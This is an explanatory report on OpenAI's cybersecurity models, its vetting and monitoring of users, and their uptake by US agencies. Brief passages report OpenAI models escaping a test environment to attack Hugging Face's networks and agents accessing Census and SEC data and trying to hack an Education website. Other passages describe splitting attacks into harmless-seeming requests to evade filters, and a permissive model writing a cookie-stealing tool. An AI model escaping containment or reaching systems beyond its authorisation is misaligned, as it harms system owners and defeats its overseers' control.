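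Firmer evidence came in August, when OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. They found that V8 sometimes skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory that should have been out of reach. The model also found a flaw that would help the attacker get past one of V8's protective barriers. Neither flaw was previously known. OpenAI reported both to Google, which issued a fix under the public identifier CVE-2026-15903.

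The largest body of evidence comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many servers run. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published the day before GPT-6 Cyber came out, describes an automated process in which AI agents look for possible flaws, confirm them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them, and write patches. OpenAI reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws with GPT-6 Cyber and developed working exploits for 948 of them, each of which could give an ordinary user administrator control of the computer.

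The complaint about old flaws is partly right here. Shao reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, leaving 360 that were not. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, says people were already discussing about a third of them in public. Even so, nearly 600 new ways to take over a Linux machine is a lot, especially in code that experts have examined for years. A working exploit for a known flaw also helps maintainers decide what to fix first.

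The objection that the flaws are hard to exploit is also partly right. OpenAI got no working exploit for 776 of the flaws it reproduced, or 45%, so counting every reproduced flaw as a serious threat would be an exaggeration. An attacker would also need some access to the computer before using any of the 948 exploits. But a working exploit is hard to dismiss as a false alarm, and these were cheap. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives the cost as roughly $1,280 per flaw, or about $1.2 million altogether.

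OpenAI's process generated patches for the flaws, but the kernel's maintainers still had to accept them, so Fadilpašić's headline that the model patched the flaws is a slight overstatement. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly.

The Firefox findings have better outside confirmation because Mozilla, the browser's maker, assessed them. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI, Mozilla classified them as high severity and began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. The model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than previously thought. Bot Mutiny cautions that the figures come from OpenAI, but also cites a report that Mozilla credited the company in its security notes for Firefox 159.

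None of these findings can be credited to the model officials saw in Washington. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the best models for security work when it came out in July, had produced exploits for only 166 Linux flaws with the same research tools. An agency choosing a model in December would learn very little from what GPT-5.4-Cyber, an even older model, could do in April.

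## How OpenAI vets users and limits what they can do

Officials who wanted to use GPT-5.4-Cyber after the demonstration had to join Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) and then pass a further check. Axios described the programme as part of a shift at OpenAI from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who gets their most sensitive abilities. This approach relies heavily on what OpenAI can find out about users, both when they apply and while they use the model.

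### From application to approval

TAC treats individuals and organisations differently. From February, individuals could pass an automated identity check. According to Willison's post on OpenAI's April announcement, they submit a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes.

Organisations request trusted access through a form, where they describe themselves, their existing relationship with OpenAI and the work they plan to do. The person submitting it declares that the answers are accurate and that they have authority to sign, then goes through a government ID check and gives some basic business information. This description is based on an undated copy of the form in Telugu, with the legal terms in English. The copy mentions access through Amazon's cloud, which OpenAI opened to its cyber customers in August, so the first applicants may have accepted different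 terms.

In April, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to the unnamed source in Axios. The form does, however, include extra terms for what OpenAI calls Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Government users may do only authorised defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. The terms rule out offensive operations, so an intelligence agency that both defends its country's networks and breaks into foreign ones could use the models only for defence. Contractors may also use this access, but only for the approved government work.

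OpenAI then decides whether to approve the request, considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve others' security. OpenAI warns on its help pages that signing a contract or buying a product does not guarantee access.

This first approval only loosened the filters on OpenAI's ordinary models. To get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a TAC member had to "further authenticate" themselves as a legitimate defender and request a higher tier. OpenAI did not explain in its April announcement what evidence this required.

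OpenAI wrote in April that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access, such as the "know your customer" checks that banks use, and that it would automate these decisions over time. If an applicant fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the result or give details of the checks behind it. Those details could help a fraudster pass next time, but withholding them leaves honest applicants guessing what went wrong.

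### Monitoring and withdrawal

OpenAI set out its plans for monitoring approved users in the fourth of the five "pillars" of its April action plan. OpenAI wants users' obligations to grow as models become more capable or permissive. These obligations include proving their identity, making legal declarations about how they will use the model, meeting basic security standards, reporting abuse and accepting monitoring.

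Automated classifiers look for signs of abuse while the model is working. OpenAI also examines activity afterwards and compares it with intelligence about known attackers. This might reveal that a user is one of these attackers, or that someone has taken over an honest user's account. OpenAI can then act against the account, warn its partners or adjust its safeguards.

Under the plan, before cutting someone off, OpenAI can block more kinds of request, slow the account down, limit how much the user can use the model, make them sign in again or move them to a lower tier. If it detects abuse, it can remove access altogether. The contract, however, lets OpenAI suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund.

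Withdrawing a user's access prevents further use of the model but does not remove a working exploit the user has already saved. OpenAI therefore has to notice misuse early, and a more capable model leaves it less time to do so.

OpenAI can also withdraw access from the wrong people. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" because of reverse engineering. OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days, and said that it had never banned reverse engineering. The article does not say whether the researcher belonged to TAC. In a separate case, OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual members the fault had affected. It apologised to them, but they had to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access.

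CISA's June order gives federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious flaws, so an agency that depended on the model could miss a deadline if it lost its account for 11 days. Agencies would be wise to keep another way of doing the work.

### The three access levels of May 2026

On 7 May OpenAI published its clearest description of what users got at each stage. By then, GPT-5.5-Cyber had replaced GPT-5.4-Cyber at the highest stage.

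| Level | What OpenAI changed | Work it was meant for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Nothing; the standard safeguards applied | General work, including programming |
| GPT-5.5 with TAC | More precise safeguards for verified defenders | Reviewing code, judging reported flaws, analysing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The most permissive model, with stronger verification and more control over accounts | Authorised attempts to break into systems, and controlled tests of whether a flaw is exploitable |

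OpenAI suggested that a team should ask for the Cyber model only if authorised work still ran into refusals.

In the React example in the previous section, the models that refused a request offered other help. The default model offered to make a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for searching logs instead of an exploit. When asked to run a command on a live machine, GPT-5.5 with TAC offered to help check systems the user owned.

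Some things were supposed to stay blocked for everyone:

- stealing credentials, such as passwords
- hiding from a system's defenders
- keeping hold of a system after breaking into it
- deploying malware
- exploiting systems that belong to someone else.

An approved user can still encounter these limits. OpenAI's filters may block a request or send it to a different model, or the model itself may decline to help.

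The list is difficult to enforce because it describes purposes, and the same code can serve more than one. In August OpenAI published its models' responses to a request for a Mac program that would decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies without triggering the computer's security prompts. Cookies can keep people logged in to websites, so a thief may be able to use them much like passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without trusted access, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. A professional tester could have a good reason to want such a program, but OpenAI's ban on stealing credentials evidently does not stop its most permissive models from writing tools that could steal them.

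### Keeping thieves out of approved accounts

An attacker who cannot pass the vetting might try to steal a vetted user's account. One common method is phishing, in which the attacker sends a link to a fake login page and collects the password the victim types there. Codes sent by text message don't prevent this, because the attacker can use the fake page to collect the code too.

From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members with access to its most capable and permissive models to switch on Advanced Account Security. This setting replaces passwords with passkeys or physical security keys, which use a secret stored on the user's device and work only with the genuine website. The setting also turns off login codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. Organisations could instead declare that their own login system resisted phishing.

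In August, OpenAI tightened the rule for individuals, announcing that all of them would need a physical security key from 1 September, though its help pages gave existing users until 1 October. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager is not enough. Members who switch off the setting or remove their only suitable key can lose access, and must then verify their identity again.

These rules make phishing much harder, but they don't cover every way of stealing access. Malware on an engineer's computer might take over a session after she has logged in. Programs connect to OpenAI's models with an API key, a long string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved internet addresses, so someone who copied a key would also need to get into the customer's network.

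An organisation's declaration about its login system is weaker evidence than a key that OpenAI can check. For example, a department might have secure logins for most staff but have forgotten about an exception for one old system.

### Authority, insiders and mistakes by the model

Checking a user's passport does not establish that a water company has agreed to let them attack its servers. Security testers normally get written permission that specifies which systems they may test, when, and by what methods. OpenAI's terms require this permission, but the company's published procedure does not include contacting the system's owner.

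GPT-5.5-Cyber's response to the React request illustrates the gap. The user gave the model a web address and asked it to run a command there. The model built a tool for attacking the address, although nothing in the published exchange established who owned it and a dishonest user could have made the same request. The model tried the tool only on a local test service, and OpenAI may have known more about the user than the example shows.

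When OpenAI published the example, it wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who was using the model, which systems they were targeting and whether the work was authorised. Its answer was to improve identity checks, define approved uses more narrowly and monitor for misuse. It could also ask users to prove that they control a public website by placing a code on it, as companies that issue web certificates do, but this would not work for a pump controller on a workbench.

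Insiders are harder to detect because they have a real job and reason to use the model. The action plan discusses insider risk in terms of protecting OpenAI's own models and secrets from people inside OpenAI. OpenAI relies mostly on customers to oversee their own staff. A customer may give access only to employees who need it, is responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts, and must report suspected misuse at once. Administrators can restrict access to particular staff and projects. The customer may know its staff far better than OpenAI does, especially if they hold security clearances. But a clearance does not stop an employee from asking the model about the wrong system, and OpenAI may see nothing odd in a penetration tester asking for exploits.

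Honest users can also cause harm if the model goes further than they intended. During a long test, an AI agent could follow a connection from the system it is supposed to examine into one that belongs to somebody else. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from "misuse or misalignment", meaning that the user or the model might do something wrong. It advises customers to run such models in isolated environments without open internet access, and to specify exactly which systems and actions they have authorised. It also "strongly" encourages users of Codex, its programming agent, to turn on a mode in which an automated reviewer checks risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should help if they set it correctly.

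OpenAI says in its application form that these measures cannot prevent all misuse, though it expects them to reduce the risk considerably.

### Zero Data Retention

Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's prompts or the model's answers. If a government agency's staff use a model to look for flaws in a tax system, their prompts and the answers amount to a list of ways to break in. The agency would want ZDR because a spy could steal a copy of that list from another organisation's servers before the agency had fixed the flaws.

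OpenAI has an equally obvious reason to keep the record. A user can split an attack into small requests that each seem harmless, first asking what a piece of code does, then why it crashes, then how to make the crash more predictable. A filter that checks each request separately might let them all through.

In April OpenAI resolved the conflict mostly in its own favour. It warned that permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention (ZDR), particularly for customers who used them through another company's platform, where OpenAI might know less about the user, the setting and the purpose. It did not rule ZDR out, but customers approved for Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) have to arrange it separately.

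Four months later, OpenAI proposed a compromise. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for suspicious patterns across related requests without showing their contents to OpenAI's staff. With zero data retention, the contents stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would store the contents on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both cases, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it appears. The customer sees the full alert and can decide whether to show OpenAI more.

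By November, OpenAI required Private Safety Processing for any project that used its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, with ZDR. An agency can therefore use the strongest model without handing over a record of its own security flaws, provided it accepts automated inspection.

The compromise may work less well for security testing than for other uses. Suppose OpenAI receives a serious alert labelled "exploit development" from a team that it has approved to develop exploits. OpenAI could not tell from the label whether the team was testing its own server or attacking someone else's, so it would have to ask. If the agency could not share the details, OpenAI would have to decide whether to trust the agency or suspend it without seeing the evidence.

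OpenAI has since opened one of the outside routes to its models that it was worried about in April. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that customers could use both of its trusted levels through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models. Customers who buy through Amazon still need OpenAI's approval.

### An invented example: testing a water utility's software

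Suppose Dana is an analyst in a state government's cyber security office. A small water utility has asked the office to test whether an attacker could get into the software that controls its pumps. Dana needs GPT-5.5-Cyber because GPT-5.5 keeps refusing to try an exploit on the utility's test server. Dana and the utility are invented, but the checks in the table come from OpenAI's published procedure and terms.

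| Step | What OpenAI checks or requires | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The office submits the form | The identity of the person applying, basic facts about the office and a description of the work | Whether the utility has agreed to the test |
| OpenAI reviews the request | Whether the office and its planned work qualify | Which servers Dana will test, unless it asks |
| The office requests the Cyber model | Stronger verification, and a declaration that logins resist phishing | Whether every login is as secure as the office declared |
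| Dana uses the model | Automated checks of her requests, and later monitoring for signs of abuse | Whether the address she enters is the test server or the one running the pumps |
| Something goes wrong | OpenAI can restrict or remove access | Where Dana or a thief has saved the exploits |

If Dana copies the wrong address from the utility's email, she could run the exploit on the server that controls the town's water. She has passed every identity check and believes she has permission. A filter might detect that the address seems to belong to a live system, but testing live systems can be authorised too. The best protection is for the utility to isolate the test server from the live one, so that she can't reach the live server even if she enters its address.

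It is also unclear whether the terms allow the test, because the utility is not part of Dana's office and may not be part of the government. Her office could argue that the test supports its approved mission, or that the state has validated the utility as protected infrastructure, but it would be safer to describe this kind of work in the application. A private security company would have a harder time justifying the same test as a commercial service, because OpenAI does not allow ordinary members to use trusted access for customer-facing services and directs them to a separate partner programme.

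### How TAC became Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI now presents Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) under the name Daybreak, which is also the name of its set of cyber-defence products. An earlier help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, described TAC as the "governance model" for Daybreak, but by November the company was calling the TAC programme itself "Daybreak Access".

In August OpenAI divided this access into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for security work. Daybreak Red gives access to the models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, for jobs such as vulnerability research, exploit testing and authorised break-ins. The three levels of May correspond roughly to the ones that OpenAI listed at the end of November:

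| May 2026 | Now | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Standard | General models with standard safeguards, and no cyber models |
| TAC | Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Cyber | Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals from general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI no longer lists GPT-5.4-Cyber among its models. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is available only to organisations that already had access, and on 1 February 2027 OpenAI will remove it from the API, through which customers' programs use its models.

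Blue does not exactly match TAC. In May, joining TAC reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest general model. Blue members now get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and need Red to loosen them. A team with Blue has to choose between the newest model and an older one that refuses less. As a partial exception, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and two of the GPT-6.1 models if their organisation also has Red.

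Red has also become more restrictive. When OpenAI introduced the two levels, it said approved individuals and organisations could get either. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although some may have it as an exception. Even organisations with Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, so access to that model is in effect a fourth level.

OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced in September that the company would approve every verified US federal, state, local or tribal government entity for Blue. Commercial applicants have no such promise, so the April statement that both groups faced the same vetting no longer holds for Blue. Government bodies can request Red, but OpenAI did not promise to approve them. Dana's office could now expect Blue once OpenAI had verified it, but would still have to apply for Red to get a cyber model for the pump test.

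Approval alone no longer changes anything, either. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and on the newer models users must also switch it on for the request. If Dana's office got Red but she forgot to turn on the setting in Codex, she would get the same safeguards as someone who had never applied.

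## From demonstration to use in US federal and state agencies

Gold reported that OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) to vetted federal, state and local offices in late April, about two weeks after saying it was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to agencies. GPT-5.5-Cyber was already coming out, so officials who applied right after the demonstration may never have used the model they saw there.

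Before scanning its systems, an agency with OpenAI's approval still had to decide that the service was safe for government data and find a way to buy it. It also needed people who could check what the model found and get the flaws fixed.

### Getting a cloud service past the security rules

OpenAI's models run in the cloud, on computers that the agencies using them do not control. A cloud service normally has to go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before federal staff put government data on it. The supplier shows once that its service meets a set of federal security requirements, and any agency can then reuse the evidence. Without FedRAMP, each agency might spend months examining the same company.

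OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, six days after the demonstration, that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached FedRAMP's Moderate level. That level covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A list of unfixed flaws in a civilian payment system would usually qualify. Classified military systems need a separate service with stricter protection.

The government had helped speed this up. FedRAMP had put ChatGPT Enterprise first on a list of services to prioritise, which entitled OpenAI to extra support. OpenAI also used a newer process, FedRAMP 20x, that relies more on automated checks.

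FedRAMP leaves the final decision to each agency. A cautious security officer could review the same evidence as other agencies and still refuse, or let staff use ChatGPT to draft letters but not to examine a tax system's source code. States have their own rules, so a supplier that has met federal requirements may have to start again in each state.

The cyber models probably reached the authorised service later than the general ones. OpenAI's April announcement mentioned GPT-5.5 but no cyber model. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* now lists every Daybreak model that commercial customers can use through the API. An earlier version mentioned only the latest general family and still listed some features as due in fall 2026. A federal team may therefore have had OpenAI's permission to use GPT-5.5-Cyber in May but no FedRAMP-authorised way to run it.

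The government version still lacks some features. Its web search uses pages that OpenAI has stored, so it can miss a flaw published that morning. An agency with three days to deal with that flaw would have to paste in the latest information.

### Buying the model and fixing what it finds

In April 2026 OpenAI's general chatbot cost federal agencies almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for the rest of the federal government, had announced in August 2025 that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA 2025). Agencies had previously paid $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users saved almost $191,000.

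But that deal came eight months before GPT-5.4-Cyber and covered ChatGPT. A team that wanted to connect a model to its own scanning tools needed API access, which OpenAI manages separately, and presumably a budget for it.

Most of the work starts after the model has found a flaw. Suppose a security team at a benefits agency uses a model to examine an old payment system and finds a real flaw. The team may have no authority to change the system, because another office owns it and a contractor maintains it. The contractor wants a new work order, and the owner doesn't want to risk installing a patch in the week when payments go out. The flaw stays open during the delay, while the agency holds a written description of how to exploit it.

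Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* quoted a person familiar with agencies' concerns, who warned in June that access to a powerful model was "not some magical silver bullet". Agencies would still have to confirm each flaw the model found and decide how to respond, and some were better prepared for this than others.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

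Anthropic faced all the same obstacles and was also fighting the government in court. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) traces the dispute to the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic would not drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove its products within six months.

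The two labels led to two lawsuits. In spring a judge in San Francisco suspended Trump's ban, while an appeals court in Washington left the Pentagon's exclusion in force. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not take part in Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Military contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

The final rulings were similarly split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the labels, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other label two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the decision.

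The appeals court judges noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority accepted that a model might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. Other companies' models could raise the same worry if they refuse requests. OpenAI's permissive models refuse less, but its terms for government users of TAC still forbid offensive operations.

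### Who could use Mythos

On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's label. Reuters covered the report in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so the report does not establish that it was using Mythos for defence. Judge Lin later wrote that the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic were inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

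Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April, the day of OpenAI's demonstration, that CISA did not have access to Mythos. Anthropic had only briefed the agency on what the model could do. OpenAI was thus courting federal cyber defenders while the main civilian cyber agency lacked Anthropic's best tool.

The White House sent mixed signals about whether other agencies would get Mythos. In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent an email about work on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* reports that an OMB spokesperson then denied that the office was giving agencies access to anything or had any policy process under way.

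The denial didn't contradict the email, because Barbaccia had written only that a release was possible and had promised more information within weeks. But an agency technology chief who read both would not have known whether to prepare for Mythos or look for something else.

By June several of those chiefs were angry. Washington Technology, citing five unnamed people, reported complaints that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, had given them almost no guidance on Mythos. Some wanted to know how to use it on their networks, and others why they couldn't have it when private companies could. Anthropic had held its own briefings for the technology chiefs in early May.

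One of the five said the White House office had largely prevented agencies from making their own decisions about AI models. If so, this could have delayed OpenAI's customers as well as Anthropic's. Another said the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. The office did not comment, so the article mainly reflects the agencies' view.

OpenAI gained at least one customer around this time. Nextgov/FCW reported that the State Department had replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in its internal AI system. GPT-4.1 is an older general model, so the switch doesn't indicate how much demand there was for GPT-5.4-Cyber, but it shows that an agency could replace one company's general model with another's fairly quickly.

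The Pentagon was also bringing in OpenAI's general products. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported plans to add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform.

### From a proposed Pentagon test to a voluntary review

While agencies waited for guidance, the White House was deciding how much control it wanted over new models. In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported on a plan that would require the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Two sources said the plan was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before Anthropic announced Mythos. A White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation.

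Such a test could have helped agencies that cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves, such as a small state office. But they would have had to wait for the Pentagon's results, and a newer model might have come out by then.

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that, according to PBS, gives the government 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected.

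The signed order made the review voluntary. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages but does not require developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models. It expressly rules out a compulsory licence and sets up a voluntary partnership in which the government, AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure find and fix software flaws.

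The Pentagon still got a part in testing through the NSA, which will run classified benchmarks under the order, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026). This arrangement differs from the one Axios described in May, which concerned models that governments were going to use. The NSA's tests may not help civilian buyers much, because a state security office is unlikely to see classified results.

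A few days later, Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Washington Technology's article, published soon afterwards, does not indicate that civilian technology chiefs had received the guidance they wanted.

### The GPT-5.5-Cyber update and the GPT-5.6 preview

The new policy affected OpenAI's models differently. On 22 June the company released a more capable update of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports that neither the White House nor OpenAI responded to questions about the update, although the administration had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

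The silence doesn't mean that the White House had approved the update or even examined it. Axios could not establish why the two companies were treated so differently, and mentioned reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration.

Four days later, on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, reports that OpenAI had briefed officials beforehand and gave them the partners' names. One possible reason the government intervened this time is that GPT-5.5-Cyber was only for vetted users, while OpenAI planned to sell GPT-5.6 to everyone.

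OpenAI accepted the request as the fastest way to a wider release, but said this kind of process should not become the default because it kept the best tools from defenders. Lehane had made a similar argument in April for releasing models widely.

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and reports that he called the government's technical abilities impressive.

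Altman's remarks suggest that officials influenced the product as well as its release date, though he did not list the changes. The government had no power to license models, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because the government was a customer and had shown with Anthropic that it was willing to restrict a company it disagreed with.

### GPT-5.6 on government accounts

In Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, an OpenAI spokesperson said federal customers could use GPT-5.6 from 10 July, a day after the public release. OpenAI did not need a new FedRAMP authorisation because the models came as part of ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had one. Agencies that had bought ChatGPT through OneGov, GSA's discount programme, could use the models under their existing arrangements.

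The Department of Health and Human Services is the clearest named example. According to a source familiar with the arrangement, all its staff got several GPT-5.6 models, including Sol. The staff got them in late July, at least a week and a half after OpenAI says the models became available to federal customers, even though the department had a contract and an authorised service.

These were general models, and the report does not mention TAC. If the department's security staff had only the standard version, they would have faced its usual refusals but could still have used it for less sensitive work such as reviewing code.

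The models arrived soon after a group of OpenAI models that included Sol escaped from a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 23 July FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told an industry audience that he did not want companies with that approach to security in the federal marketplace. Agencies nevertheless kept their access to GPT-5.6.

In September, DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, covered OpenAI's disclosure about its agents' activity on systems belonging to the Census Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might break into government systems unintentionally. Agencies need to find their flaws before an AI agent does, but they also have a reason to be careful about giving such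 an agent access to their networks.

### The September 2026 agreement

OpenAI and GSA announced a new agreement on 10 September that replaced the $1 offer. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that the offer was due to end on 30 September. Similar deals for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were also about to expire, and GSA had not announced renewals for either.

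| | August 2025 deal | New deal, 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can buy | Federal agencies | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Licence fee | $1 per agency per year | None; normally $15 per user per month |
| Charge for use | The $1 covered all of an agency's users | Half price, with no minimum order |
| Daybreak Blue | The deal came before Daybreak | Half price; OpenAI will approve every verified government body |
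| Daybreak Red | The deal came before Daybreak | Full commercial price; government bodies must apply |

GSA confirms the length of the deal, the half-price usage and the lack of a minimum order, but its announcement does not mention Daybreak. The terms for Blue and Red come from OpenAI, so an agency should check that its own contract includes them before relying on them.

The licence is now free, but agencies pay for what they use. An agency that rarely uses ChatGPT will pay very little, but one that runs a model on millions of lines of code could get a large bill that is hard to predict. OpenAI promises to provide usage estimates and spending controls.

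A rough calculation suggests that staff will often cost more than the model. Suppose a state security office uses GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the Blue models, to review some old software. Over several passes, the model reads 200 million tokens of code and writes 10 million tokens of notes and reports. Sol's launch price was $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, so the job would cost $1,300, or $650 with the government discount.

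If the model reports 100 possible flaws and an analyst needs two hours to check each one, the checking alone would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, and cost $10,000 at $50 an hour, before any fixes. The amounts of code and labour are invented, and a longer investigation could use far more tokens. But for a job like this, the office would gain more from another analyst than from a bigger discount.

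State and local bodies may be able to get more help. A week before the GSA agreement, OpenAI promised $1 billion worldwide in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It aimed for defenders to use all the subsidised access within six months. The programme would start in the United States and give priority to organisations with few security resources, including state and local governments and operators of essential services such as water and electricity.

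### How many agencies use the models for defence?

The large numbers in these announcements mostly refer to people who could use OpenAI's products. OpenAI says the September agreement makes about 23 million public-sector workers eligible, and that more than one million government employees already have access to ChatGPT. It does not say how many use it regularly. Only a small fraction of these workers would work in cyber security.

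OpenAI's figures for Daybreak come closer to measuring use. In September the company said thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it. The organisations include defence and law enforcement bodies as well as private security companies, but OpenAI gives no separate total for government.

OpenAI also said that a meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure measures attendance at a meeting.

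Several public bodies have reported specific uses or results, but for other kinds of work:

| Public body | What it used OpenAI's models for | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Its internal AI system | None published |
| Department of Health and Human Services | General staff access to GPT-5.6 | None published |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Reviews of public-health research | Most first reports in under 30 minutes, instead of days or months; 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains |
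| Georgia Department of Revenue | Digitising tax forms | 15 minutes per form, instead of up to two weeks |
| North Carolina Department of State Treasurer | Finding unclaimed property | Millions of dollars that the state might return to residents |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | A preliminary model for fusion research | Hours of work instead of possibly months |

The last four results come from OpenAI's announcement of the GSA agreement. They suggest that public bodies can put the company's general models to use and save time with them. In the same list, OpenAI says that Daybreak is helping government defenders work faster and better on vulnerabilities and malware. That entry is the only one of the five without a named agency or a figure.

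An agency could publish totals without revealing which of its systems had flaws. The most useful figures would be how many of the flaws the model reported were real, how many the agency fixed, and how long this took compared with its usual methods.

The best account of defensive use by state and local bodies comes from the water sector. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. It says teams used this support to review code and system settings, confirm flaws, and write and test patches without interrupting water service. OpenAI is thus reporting actual use, not just eligibility, but it does not name the states or utilities or say how many flaws they fixed.

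A pilot that began in September could produce better evidence. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (2026) is working with OpenAI to test the company's technology with state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The Center runs MS-ISAC, through which thousands of public bodies share information about cyber threats. Participants will differ in size, region and experience, so the pilot may show whether a small town's IT office can benefit as much as a large state agency. The Center plans to publish guidance and lessons learned, but it did not set a date or say whether it would count the flaws participants fix.

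## Access for the Five Eyes and other allied governments

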